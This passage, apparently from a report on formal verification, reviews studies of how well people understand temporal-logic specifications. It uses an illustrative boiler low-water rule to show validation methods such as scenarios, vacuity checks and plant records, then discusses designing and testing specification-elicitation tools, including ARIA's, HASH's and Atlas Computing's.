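Researchers often describe formal specifications as easy for people to interpret. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) looked at 25 papers on temporal logic that made such claims and found that none had tested them on people. They then tested the claim themselves with 62 participants, using signal temporal logic, a relative of metric temporal logic for measured quantities such as position or pressure.

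The participants saw a map for a game of capture the flag and a set of rules limiting how a robot could move. The robot had to fetch a flag and bring it home without getting too close to its opponents, which stood still. Participants had to decide whether every route that obeyed the rules would win, some would lose, or no route could obey the rules. Each person judged 30 cases and got 45% right on average. Guessing at random among the three answers would get 33% right.

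Some rules appeared as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but it didn't make them significantly more accurate. Those who knew more about formal methods scored somewhat higher. However, the 13 who knew the most were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

People were also usually right about rules that guaranteed a win but wrong about rules that allowed a loss, which is the more dangerous error. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants stopped once they found one winning route. An engineer would make the same mistake by checking the boiler rule against a single imagined night on which it works.

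If people approve rules because they explore too little, making them explore should help. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same laboratory, tested this with 55 participants, who could answer only "always wins" or "can lose". Two groups had to draw example routes before answering, either three winning routes or one losing route. For one of these groups, software rejected any route that broke the rules. A third group drew nothing.

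Overall accuracy was 65%, when guessing would score 50%. The groups that drew routes took about twice as long as the group that didn't, but their scores of 66% and 67% were not significantly better than its 62%. When the rules allowed a loss, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with routes that obeyed the rules. This makes sense, because winning routes are easy to find even when the rules are faulty, and finding three of them doesn't show that no losing route exists.

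One participant's better idea was to imagine a robot that was trying to get caught and ask whether the rules would stop it. The boiler's engineer can similarly imagine a controller built to wreck the boiler without breaking any rules.

### Reading, writing and judging one scenario

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied such errors in *Little Tricky Logic* after two of them attended a robot-planning talk where neither the speaker nor the audience noticed a mistake in the introduction to temporal logic. Over two years they surveyed students in three runs of a logic course and 29 researchers who had encountered linear temporal logic, the version without clock times. The researchers got 15% of their answers wrong when translating formulas into English and 28% wrong when translating English into formulas. For students in the later surveys, the figures were about 23% and 47%. The most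 common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out an "always".

Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later collected over 3,000 answers from other groups, including researchers at a symposium on temporal logic in AI (*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*). The table shows the share of wrong answers.

| Group | Judging whether one scenario satisfies a formula | Describing a formula in English | Writing a formula |
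|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers at the symposium | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| Students on a course that uses temporal logic, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| The same course, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Beginners with only a textbook | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| The same beginners' class after a lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The groups answered different sets of questions, so comparing rows isn't safe. But in every row, people made the fewest mistakes about a single scenario and the most when writing. This is the best evidence for showing a plant engineer scenarios instead of formulas. The engineer's task is even easier, because the engineer doesn't need to know the formula and only has to judge whether the boiler should behave as the scenario shows.

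### Simpler wording and better hints

How a formula is written makes some difference to how well people understand it. Shahar Maoz and Ilia Shevrin tested how well 181 participants understood 59 Boolean formulas, which combine true-or-false statements with "and", "or" and "not". According to Chechik and colleagues' summary of the study, removing negations and using fewer operators were among the changes that helped most. Maoz and Shevrin then wrote software that rewrites formulas to be more readable, and a second experiment with 57 participants gave strong evidence that it works. *Understanding Logical Expressions with Negations*, an experiment with 205 professional developers, also found that negations, especially double negations, generally slow people down.

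For the boiler, "The burners must not be lit unless the reading is not low" means the same as "When the reading is low, the burners must be out", but few engineers would want to check the longer version. Simpler wording won't prevent every mistake. Many of the errors that Greenman and colleagues found involve time, which Boolean formulas leave out.

Hints can help people repair a formula, but only very specific ones. In *Assessing the impact of hints in learning formal specification*, Cunha, Macedo and colleagues gave 85 computing students 12 faulty specifications to correct on Alloy4Fun, a website for practising the formal language Alloy.

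| Hint | Average number corrected, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| None | 5.67 |
| Exact location of the error | 9.12 |
| A counterexample | 5.42 |
| A plain-language description of what the faulty version meant | 4.75 |

A week later, the students wrote 12 specifications from scratch without hints. The four groups did about equally well, so none of the hints had improved what the students retained. A software fault affected the counterexamples in three of the 12 tasks, but the conclusions were the same when Cunha and colleagues analysed only the unaffected half.

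The students' task differed from a plant engineer's, so these results are weaker evidence against methods that rely on counterexamples and paraphrases than they seem. The students already knew what the specification should mean and had to work out how to write it. A plant engineer has to notice that a behaviour is wrong, and the analyst can then change the formula. The one hint that worked for the students, pointing to the exact error, would be unavailable to the engineer because it requires knowing the right formula in advance. *Right or Wrong* (2024) describes other studies of Alloy users that fit this division of work. Seeing a few valid and invalid scenarios before writing helped people understand what they had to express, but they struggled to refine a formula using only pictures of scenarios.

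### From students to plant engineers

None of these experiments tested plant engineers, who might do better or worse than the people tested. A boiler engineer knows what low water does and would probably recognise a bad outcome sooner than Siu's participants, who had only just learned the game. But most plant engineers have had less training in logic than Greenman's students.

Knowing the plant can also mislead the expert. In *Evaluating formal specifications*, Vinter (1998) found that how people reason about formal statements depends partly on whether the statements have realistic content and whether they contain negatives. According to Siu and colleagues, even trained computer scientists in Vinter's studies fell back on everyday reasoning when a specification referred to real things. An engineer who knows that the gauge normally tracks the water level may mistake a rule about the gauge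 reading for a rule about the water level itself.

Applying the percentages to a power station would be a mistake. The tendency to approve is more likely to carry over, because Vinter found it in a different notation and Siu and colleagues found signs of it when they reanalysed Greenman's data. The result on retention also matters for an engineer who reviews formulas once a year, because a training session from last spring may not be enough.

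### Paraphrases, scenarios and predictions

The analyst can begin by reading the formula back in plain words, preferably without looking at the engineer's original sentence. The result might be, "Whenever the gauge shows less than −250 mm for 3 seconds without a break, the fire must be out at some moment in the next second." This takes a minute and may expose a wrong number or a missing exception. Since English versions of formulas didn't make Siu's participants more accurate, the engineer's agreement should be treated as weak evidence that the formula matches what they meant.

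Next, the analyst describes short sequences of events and asks the engineer whether each would be acceptable. The engineer answers before seeing whether the formula allows the sequence, because a person who tends to say yes will probably agree with a verdict they have already seen. The experiments didn't compare this order with the reverse, but it takes no extra work.

| Scenario | Engineer's answer | Formula |
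|---|---|---|
| After a load change, the reading dips to −260 mm for 2 seconds and the burners stay lit | Acceptable | Accepts |
| The reading goes low and stays low, and the burners go out after 6 seconds | Unacceptable | Rejects |
| The reading repeatedly goes low for 2.9 seconds and then flickers above −250 mm for an instant, and the burners stay lit | Unacceptable | Accepts |
| The burners trip with the reading at 0 mm and nothing wrong | Unacceptable | Accepts |
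| A technician testing the gauge holds the reading at −300 mm for a minute while an operator watches the water through a sight glass, and the burners stay lit | Acceptable | Rejects |

The formula's results differ from the engineer's judgments in the last three cases. The flickering reading shows that the rule is too weak, and the analyst could correct it by ignoring recoveries shorter than, say, a tenth of a second. The unnecessary trip needs a separate rule. The gauge test shows that the rule is too strict, but the fix is less obvious, because an exception for tests would leave the boiler unprotected if somebody forgot to end a test. Plant staff might prefer to test the gauge only when the burners are off.

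The analyst doesn't have to invent all the scenarios. Siu and colleagues recommend asking people which of several specifications is right, because people tend to approve a specification when it is the only one they are shown. In *Eventually, Understanding* (2026), Prasad, Greenman and colleagues present PICK, a tool that does this without requiring anyone to read a formula. It starts from several candidate formulas, which may come from a language model, and adds variants that contain common misconceptions. It then finds scenarios that one candidate accepts and another rejects, and asks the person to classify them. In a user study, people with essentially no knowledge of temporal logic made a median of 8 classifications with three candidates and 13 with nine. If the answers eliminate every candidate, PICK reports this. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*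 (2026) describes a similar method, in which the person only labels scenarios and answers questions in ordinary language.

Language models can also write test scenarios directly from the requirement. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) evaluates this on four small formal models from Alloy4Fun, using real student mistakes. These are a better test than artificial mistakes, which may be easier to catch.

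With all these methods, if every candidate formula mentions only the gauge reading and the burners, so will every scenario that distinguishes them. The engineer could answer every question correctly and never be shown a case in which the reading doesn't match the water.

### A gauge stuck at −100 mm

To find such a case, the analyst can have software search the world model for the worst course of events it allows. Hurley and colleagues suggest automatically showing people edge cases, using a feature of signal temporal logic that gives each scenario a margin as well as a verdict. For the safety specification "always (true level ≥ −400 mm)", the margin is the smallest value that

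true level + 400

takes at any moment. If the lowest level is −390 mm, the margin is 10 mm, and if it is −425 mm, the margin is −25 mm and the scenario breaks the specification. The software looks for scenarios with the smallest margins. Even if none breaks the specification, the analyst can show the engineer several different near misses and ask whether any of them is too close.

Suppose the water level and the gauge reading are both at −100 mm when the gauge sticks, and the feedwater then fails. The reading stays at −100 mm and never falls below −250 mm, so the rule never requires a trip, and a controller that leaves the burners lit obeys it. At 35 mm per second, the true level falls from −100 mm to −400 mm in about 8.6 seconds.

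The formula correctly translates the engineer's sentence, so rereading it won't reveal the problem. The problem is in the assumption that connects the gauge reading to the water level. If the reading in the world model follows the true level apart from brief dips, the search won't include a stuck gauge, and the proof that the tubes are safe will succeed.

Once an operator has mentioned that the gauge sticks, the analyst should correct the world model first, by allowing it to stick at any value. The proof then fails, as it should. To restore it, the owners could fit a second gauge, and the analyst could require a trip when either reading stays low:

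G((G[0,3] low₁ ∨ G[0,3] low₂) → F[3,4] trip).

If the first gauge sticks at −100 mm, the second passes −250 mm after about 4.3 seconds. The burners go out at most 4 seconds later, when the water is at −390 mm. That leaves the same 10 mm margin as before.

The new proof assumes that at most one gauge sticks at a time. The maintenance engineer needs to confirm that the gauges don't share a pipe that could block both. Two gauges also give the controller two chances to trip a healthy boiler. An alarm for when the readings differ by more than 100 mm would be useful, because it could reveal a stuck gauge before the water gets low. The 60 mm dips wouldn't set it off.

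A cheaper repair would use the flow meters. If much more steam is leaving than water is entering and the gauge reading doesn't change, the gauge is probably faulty. This check would have to work quickly, because a gauge that sticks at −240 mm leaves only about 4.6 seconds before the tubes overheat.

### A threshold of −2500 mm

Suppose someone types −2500 instead of −250 in the definition of *low*. The gauge can show only values between −600 and +600 mm (another illustrative range), so *low* is never true. In logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its condition is false. The rule therefore holds in every scenario (logicians say it holds *vacuously*), even when the controller does nothing while the tubes overheat, and proving that the controller obeys it is trivial.

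A reader can easily miss the extra zero in a paraphrase, but software can test for rules that nothing can trigger. The analyst asks the verifier for any course of events in which the reading stays low for 3 seconds. If the world model allows none, the rule can never act. Another way is to replace the required response with something impossible,

G(G[0,3] low → false),

and run the proof again. For a working rule, this proof should fail. If it succeeds, the trigger never occurs and the response made no difference. Both tests also expose a world model whose assumptions contradict each other, because such a model allows no course of events at all.

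The tests work here only if the world model includes the gauge's range, because the simple formula for the boiler's falling water level has no lower limit. Without the range, the software would let the reading fall to −2500 mm about 64 seconds after it passed −250 mm, and would report that the rule can be triggered.

The fix is to correct the number and add the permitted range to the glossary, so that software rejects any threshold outside it. But a threshold mistyped as −520 mm is within the range and would pass both tests, even though the tubes overheat when the water falls to −400 mm. To catch that error, the verifier has to check that the rule and the world model together keep the water above that level. This check would also have caught −2500.

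No such check protects the safety specification itself. If someone typed its limit as −4000 mm instead of −400 mm, the proof would succeed however badly the controller behaved. The range check might catch this error, or an engineer might notice that the formula accepts a scenario in which the drum runs dry.

### Comparing the rule with plant records

Running the rule on the plant's records can show whether real events would have satisfied it. Flemström, Gustafsson and Kobetski (2018) describe a way of writing vehicle tests that suits this purpose. Each test has a guard, which determines when the test applies, and an assertion, which must then be true. In their example, the guard is that the driver has engaged reverse gear with the electrical system on, and the assertion is that the rear lamp is on. A recording in which nobody reverses provides no evidence about the lamp. Software that runs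 the boiler's rule on old records should likewise list "never triggered" separately from "passed".

Suppose that, in ten years of records, the reading stayed low for 3 seconds on four occasions, each time during a slow fall. On three of them, the operators tripped the burners, but later than the new rule allows. On the fourth, they left the fire lit because the feedwater was already recovering. The engineer has to decide whether the fourth was a sound decision the rule should permit or a near miss it should prevent. With the threshold at −2500 mm, the count would be zero, which should surprise anyone who remembers the alarms. But that wouldn't prove the threshold was wrong, because a rule against a very rare event may go untriggered for decades.

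The records must be detailed enough to check the rule. If the plant stores one reading every 5 seconds, nobody can tell whether the reading stayed low for 3 seconds, and a 2-second dip may not appear at all. A record may also end in the middle of an event. If it stops 2 seconds after the reading goes low, it can't show whether the controller met the deadline, so the software should mark the case as undecided. Greenman and colleagues found that people often made mistakes about the length of a record when using the version of temporal logic made for finite records.

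Records can improve the world model too. The analyst can search them for periods when the reading did not change for a minute while the steam and feedwater flows differed. The gauge may have stuck during each of these periods, and an operator may remember what happened.

### When the plant changes

A rule that passes all these checks may become unsafe even if nobody edits it. Suppose the owners install larger burners, which can lower the water level by 40 mm per second. In the 4 seconds the rule allows, the level now falls 160 mm, reaching −410 mm before the fire goes out. The same can happen if wear makes the fuel valve take 1.5 seconds to close instead of 1. The burners then go out 4.5 seconds after the first low reading, and at 35 mm per second the water has fallen to about −408 mm.

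What the analyst has to repeat depends on what changed:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New version of the AI controller | The proof that it obeys the rule |
| New burners, pumps or fuel valve | The elicited ranges, the proofs, and the scenarios that relied on the old figures |
| Replaced, moved or recalibrated gauge | The never-triggered tests, the questions about dips and sticking, and the comparison with new records |
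| New way of operating, such as daily start-ups | The interviews and the full scenario review |
| An alarm or trip that surprised somebody | A review of that event as a new scenario |

A new controller that uses the same sensors and valves doesn't require another session with the engineer, because the world model still describes the plant and the safety specification still describes what the engineer wants. Changing the plant itself usually requires another session.

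Repeating the checks takes much less work if the analyst has stored every scenario with the engineer's answer and the reason for it. Chechik and colleagues report that 62% of the code in Pamela Zave's formal model of network architecture exists only for validation. This is one very careful modeller's practice rather than a standard, but a plant that budgets only for writing the formulas probably budgets too little.

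Software can rerun stored scenarios in minutes and list those on which the formula's result has changed, but it misses cases where the engineer's answer should change and the formula's result doesn't. With the old burners, the engineer was right to accept a trip after 4 seconds. With the new ones, the tubes overheat, but the trip still satisfies the formula and matches the stored answer. Each answer therefore needs a link to the facts it relied on, such as the fastest fall and the valve's closing time, so that the engineer is asked again if any of them changes. The maintenance staff who time the valve also need to know that the proof depends on it closing within 1 second, and whom to tell if it takes longer.

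## Designing the elicitation tool through requirements work and prototypes

By now the analyst working on the boiler has a glossary, a world model, several rules, a list of scenarios with the engineer's answers, and a record of the facts behind each answer. Keeping all this up to date in a spreadsheet would be tedious and error-prone, so suppose the plant wants software for it. The people who build such software usually know more about formal methods than about power stations, and they can misunderstand the engineer just as an analyst can. They therefore need to do requirements engineering for the tool itself.

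### Finding out who will use it

The developers start by listing the tool's users and what each has to do. For the illustrative boiler, the analyst would use the tool every day, the engineer a few times a year, and the regulator perhaps once. The technician who times the fuel valve might never use the tool, even though the proof depends on the valve closing within 1 second.

Next, the developers watch how people do these jobs now. They might learn that the engineer keeps the trip settings on a marked-up drawing and that the technician enters valve timings in a maintenance database. They write short stories about people using the future tool. In one, a technician times the valve at 1.5 seconds and enters the figure in the database as usual. The next morning, the engineer gets a message that the low-water proof no longer holds. From this story, the developers learn that the tool has to read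 the maintenance database, which they could easily miss if they began by drawing the tool's main screen.

After that they build a simple prototype, test it and revise it. For their master's thesis, *Designing AI-Assisted Writing Interfaces for Requirements Engineering*, Davidsson and Öljemark (2026) followed this process at the European engineering arm of the carmaker Geely. To design an AI assistant for engineers who write requirements, they interviewed staff, sketched the screens, built a working prototype, and had users think aloud while trying it.

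Most of the problems the tests revealed were simple, such as unclear terms and buttons. The first version rated each requirement for "Language", "Testability" and "Focus". The final version has a "Clarity" section and a pop-up that defines the categories.

The interviews raised a more basic doubt about writing assistants, which mostly help with wording. Davidsson and Öljemark's notes include the views that wording a requirement is a small job compared with the work before it, and that limited information is the biggest problem. The boiler tool's developers would want to know this before writing any code.

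### What grid operators need at different times

*Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) studies operators at TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany. TenneT already has an AI tool that suggests ways to prevent overloaded lines, but operators can't give the tool any information.

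In two control room sessions, senior and regional operators thought aloud about their decisions. Their decisions depended on how much time they had and how certain the forecast was. A day ahead, they have plenty of time, but the weather forecasts disagree. When a line fails without warning, they know what is wrong but have to act quickly.

Koster and colleagues therefore designed three ways of working with the AI instead of one:

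- After a sudden failure, the operator limits the AI's search to one region and less than five minutes, and chooses a single plan.
- Later the same day, the operator fixes part of a plan, asks for another calculation, and builds up a series of steps.
- For the next day, the operator asks for plans under two different forecasts and has the AI test each plan against the other forecast.

They also proposed an interface built around a timeline that runs from the present to 48 hours ahead. They do not report how many operators took part, and they do not test the interface in the paper, so the study is better evidence about what to build than about whether the interface works.

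TenneT's tool helps people choose actions, not write specifications, but the boiler tool would face a similar difference in timing. An engineer can spend 20 minutes at a desk on a counterexample. A warning that the boiler is behaving in a way the world model doesn't allow could arrive during a shift. If the water is already at −250 mm and falling at 35 mm per second, the operator has about four seconds, too little time to read an explanation. The developers should design separate interfaces for reviewing counterexamples and for showing warnings.

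### Sketches, hidden helpers and working software

Each kind of prototype answers different questions.

| Prototype | What it can reveal | What it tends to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Paper sketches | Confusing words, missing steps, steps in the wrong order | Delays, and how people react to the software's mistakes |
| A person playing the software's part | What people ask for and how they phrase it | Mistakes that software would make and a person wouldn't |
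| A working demonstration | Real errors, delays and workarounds | Problems outside the examples its developers chose |

A paper sketch might take an hour. The developers draw a form for the low-water rule with a box labelled "within __ seconds" and ask the engineer to fill it in. If the engineer asks "From when?", the developers have found an ambiguity that would otherwise have ended up in the software. People also tend to criticise a pencil drawing more freely than a finished-looking screen, because the drawing obviously took little work.

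In a Wizard of Oz study, a person plays the part of the software. The engineer types into what looks like a finished program, and an analyst in another room writes the replies. This lets the developers see how engineers phrase their requests before building anything that has to understand them. However, the analyst may understand requests that the software would misread. An analyst who knows that "the level" can mean either the actual water level or the reading may work out which one the engineer meant without noticing the ambiguity. Giving the analyst a script that includes some mistakes helps. A script is useful even now that a language model could write the replies, because it ensures that every participant sees the same mistake at the same point.

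Developers need working software to find out whether an engineer can follow a 40-step counterexample or gives up waiting for the verifier. AI has made working demonstrations so easy to build that developers may be tempted to skip the other two kinds of prototype. This is reasonable if they want to learn about speed or errors. If they don't yet know whether the engineer needs the tool, a polished demonstration may lead the engineer to comment on the layout instead of the need. Developers should also let the engineer operate the software, because running it themselves shows only that it can work.

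### Changing the notation for TCAS II

Feedback from reviewers can change a formal language as well as the software around it. TCAS II warns airline pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. In the early 1990s, Nancy Leveson, Mats Heimdahl and colleagues wrote a formal specification of its requirements for the US aviation regulator. Regulatory staff and industry representatives, most of whom were not logicians, reviewed the specification as it developed.

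At first, the researchers wrote the conditions in ordinary logical notation, which became unreadable as the conditions grew. They replaced it with tables of a kind that could also show when to trip the illustrative boiler's burners:

| Condition | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First gauge low for 3 seconds | True | Any |
| Second gauge low for 3 seconds | Any | True |
| Boiler shut down for maintenance | False | False |

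The burners must trip if every entry in at least one column matches. An engineer can check one column at a time without knowing the symbols for "and" and "or".

The language also used internal events, which let a change in one part of the model trigger changes in others. People found these chains hard to follow and made mistakes with them, so the researchers left internal events out of their next language instead of insisting on more training. As at Darlington, where engineers' complaints led to more readable tables, the evidence comes from the developers' own account, not a controlled comparison. But the reviewers were actual users who had a real system to approve.

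### Demonstrating a rule on a mock control panel

Around 2000, the computer scientist David Harel proposed a method that lets users specify rules without writing any notation. The user gets a mock interface with working buttons and displays but no behaviour behind them. To "play in" a rule, the user presses a button and then sets the display to what it should show. Software records this as a formal diagram, which can distinguish what must happen from what may happen. Harel and Rami Marelly also developed "play-out", in which the software operates the mock interface according to the recorded rules so the user can see the resulting behaviour.

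The boiler's engineer could drag the gauge to −260 mm, move the clock forward 3 seconds and switch off the burner light. During play-out, the engineer might then see the burners relight as soon as the reading recovers, which they hadn't thought to forbid.

A single demonstration doesn't show how general the rule should be. The engineer chose −260 mm, but the rule has to cover every reading below −250 mm, so somebody still has to state the limit. The engineer also can't demonstrate a stuck gauge if the mock panel shows the gauge but not the water. Adding a picture of the drum with its true level would fix this, but the panel's designer has to know that the reading can differ from the true level to think of including it, and so has to interview the operators before drawing the panel.

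### ARIA's interface strand

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme included requirements work for its own tools. In a call for proposals in February 2025, ARIA offered £14.2 million for two areas of work, one on the underlying software and the other, called TA1.3, on interfaces. The call's main examples of what the interfaces should support can be applied to the boiler:

| Use in the 2025 call | Equivalent for the boiler |
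|---|---|
| Elicit safety specifications from different stakeholders | Ask the engineer, the operators and the neighbours what they can accept |
| Write world models and specifications with AI assistants | Draft the low-water rule |
| Help domain experts audit, review and edit models | Let an operator add a sticking gauge |
| Update models and specifications after counterexamples | Add the second gauge to the rule |
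| Review guarantees and sample courses of events | Replay the case in which the water reaches −390 mm |
| Check live data against the world model | Warn when the reading falls faster than the model allows |

The interface teams had to gather requirements from the programme's other teams, which ARIA calls Creators, and frequently produce prototypes and demonstrations. ARIA accepted that some requirements would become clear only during the project. After 12 months, it would decide whether each team should continue, based on how well the team had identified, designed and tested a small set of interfaces. Success over the full 30 months would depend on "user reviews from Creators across the entire programme", covering relevance, usefulness and performance.

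This measure is sensible for tools whose first users are other researchers, but it would not show that a plant engineer can use them. For example, a mathematician might give an excellent review to an editor for string diagrams, a graphical notation from category theory, even if a boiler engineer couldn't use it. The teams working on applications were closer to industry, and their work included finding out what particular industries needed, but studying power stations is still different from running one.

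In its May 2026 programme thesis, ARIA kept all these broad aims and added "scalable oversight", which means helping people follow research that moves orders of magnitude faster than they are used to. The software would direct their attention where it is most needed and let them trace each choice back to its origin.

The expected users also seem to have changed. The 2025 list names domain experts who audit and edit models, while the 2026 section on interfaces refers to stakeholders and to a small human team supervising many AI agents. Because the programme's first applications are now in cybersecurity, its first outside users will probably be software engineers. The programme could then build excellent tools for people who already read code and leave the boiler engineer's needs for later.

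The thesis sets out goals rather than results, and does not repeat the plan to judge success by user reviews. Work was due to start in early June 2025, so the 12-month decision was due shortly after the thesis appeared.

### What HASH has released

HASH, a company that makes simulation software, announced in May 2026 that it leads TA1.3. It has published two relevant tools, Petrinaut and Brunch.

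Petrinaut is a browser-based editor for Petri nets, the diagrams that ARIA used for its nitrogen tank. HASH's *Text-to-simulation* (2026) describes the editor's AI assistant, which is designed to "interview first, build second". The assistant asks about the main states and events, what the user wants to measure, and which what-if cases matter. It then draws the net and writes the code for its timing and probabilities. If the code doesn't compile, the assistant uses the error messages to correct it.

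Petrinaut already exists, and anyone can try it. HASH says people can build a model in "minutes rather than days", but it cites no study. Asking questions first is a good idea, but users who are unsure can let the assistant make "educated guesses" and refine them later. For the boiler, the assistant might guess the valve's closing time, and the tool should keep that guess visibly marked until somebody supplies the real figure. The assistant's error checks can find code that doesn't run, but they would miss a model that wrongly assumes the gauge never sticks, because that model still runs.

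Brunch, which HASH began in March 2026, is at an earlier stage. It uses AI to interview a user about a project idea, in phases covering background, design, requirements and acceptance criteria, and produces a structured specification. In late May, the project's page, HASH's *Brunch* (2026), described the tool as immature and "for experimentation only". In a June version of its instructions, HASH wrote, "We do not yet recommend using it." Users have to install a programming environment and put an access key in a settings file, so most plant engineers would need help to start an interview.

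HASH also reported developing and testing tools with companies. This work covers chemical and biopharmaceutical manufacturing, and HASH was looking for partners in other industries. The tests could provide the evidence that researchers' reviews cannot, but the announcement includes no findings from them.

### CatColab and Atlas Computing

CatColab's developers can learn from experts outside their own group. The epidemiologists' workshop in January 2026 gave them useful feedback, but it wasn't a usability test, in which people attempt set tasks and somebody counts what goes wrong. Hosgood's list of his own mistakes may help a designer more. For example, he misspelt the name of a box as "inteferon", which suggests that the software could warn users when two names are nearly identical. But Hosgood is a mathematician, and a plant engineer might have trouble much earlier than he did.

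Atlas Computing, a nonprofit founded in October 2023, set out to build small prototypes based on the same ideas as ARIA's programme, without ARIA's funding. It planned tools that would elicit specifications from ordinary language or old code and formalise them. *AI-assisted coding* (2024), a May talk about a roadmap that Atlas wrote with the Topos Institute, promised simple demonstrations of what language models could already do. In July, Atlas's head, Miyazono (2024), announced in *Atlas Computing updates* a contract with Topos to build prototypes from the roadmap.

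Miyazono (2025) reports in *Atlas Computing updates* that by March 2025 Atlas had a grant to prototype tools for generating and validating specifications, beginning with descriptions of cryptography. Cryptography is a reasonable place to start, but it is easier to specify than a boiler in one respect, because a cryptographic method usually has a precise written description. In April, Miyazono reported that two more people were joining the project part-time and that Atlas was sending monthly updates to the funder, Schmidt Sciences.

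In November 2025, Miyazono described a new strategy for Atlas of helping specialists start organisations to tackle neglected AI problems. In February 2026, Miyazono reported on recruitment and fundraising for that strategy, and on a project to formalise an Amazon software library. Neither update includes results from the specification prototypes. The updates are evidence that Atlas had money and staff for the work, but not that its tools helped anyone notice a wrong specification.

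### A test plan for the boiler tool

The boiler tool's developers could answer that question with a small trial. They might recruit 24 engineers and operators from several plants, none of whom has studied temporal logic or helped design the tool. (All the numbers in this plan are illustrative.) People who helped design it would already know its vocabulary, so they would make it look easier to use than it is.

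The trial uses a simulator so that it can test tacit knowledge while the researchers still know the right answers. Each participant first runs a simulated boiler for an hour. The gauge reading dips by 60 mm for 2 seconds after each change in load, and the gauge sticks once. Nobody points out either fault. The researchers can then see whether the tool's questions lead participants to mention what they saw.

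Each participant then does three tasks:

1. State what the controller must do when the water is low.
2. Review 20 finished rules, five of which contain planted errors, such as a threshold of −520 mm instead of −250 mm or a deadline that starts too late.
3. Find the rules that no longer protect the tubes when the fuel valve takes 1.5 seconds to close instead of 1.

For comparison, the participants do the same tasks without the tool, for a second simulated boiler with different faults. They work instead with an analyst who has the plant's documents, a spreadsheet and a plain-English version of each rule. Comparing the tool with a blank page would overstate its benefit, because no well-run plant would write its safety rules that way. The analyst must not know about the simulator's faults or the planted errors. Half the participants start with the tool and half with the analyst, so that practice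 and tiredness don't favour either method. The boilers are also swapped between the two methods, in case one boiler is easier.

| Measure | How to score it |
|---|---|
| Correct constraints | Run each participant's rules on 50 hidden scenarios and count the wrong verdicts, with dangerous ones listed separately |
| Missed errors | Count the planted errors that participants approve and the correct rules that they reject |
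| Time | Record the participant's minutes and the analyst's minutes separately |
| Confidence against accuracy | Subtract the percentage of correct answers from the average stated confidence |

Counting wrongly rejected rules prevents a participant from getting a perfect score by rejecting everything. For the last measure, participants state how sure they are of each answer. Someone who is 90% sure on average but right only 60% of the time is overconfident by 30 percentage points. A tool that people enjoy using could still leave the plant less safe than the spreadsheet did if it makes them more confident but no more accurate.

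The developers should first try the whole procedure on three or four other people, using paper sketches where they can, and fix what goes wrong. They should then leave the tool unchanged until the main trial is over, so that every participant tests the same tool. They should also decide beforehand what would count as failure. For this boiler, failure should include missing a larger number of dangerous errors than the comparison method does, however much time the tool saves.

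A trial of this size is better at exposing a bad tool than at showing that a good one is safe. Even if 12% of all engineers would approve the −520 mm threshold when using the tool, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance that none of the 24 participants approved it.

The researchers should also bring the participants back after three months, because an engineer may use the tool only a few times a year. The second session needs only the 20-rule review, with new planted errors and no refresher course.
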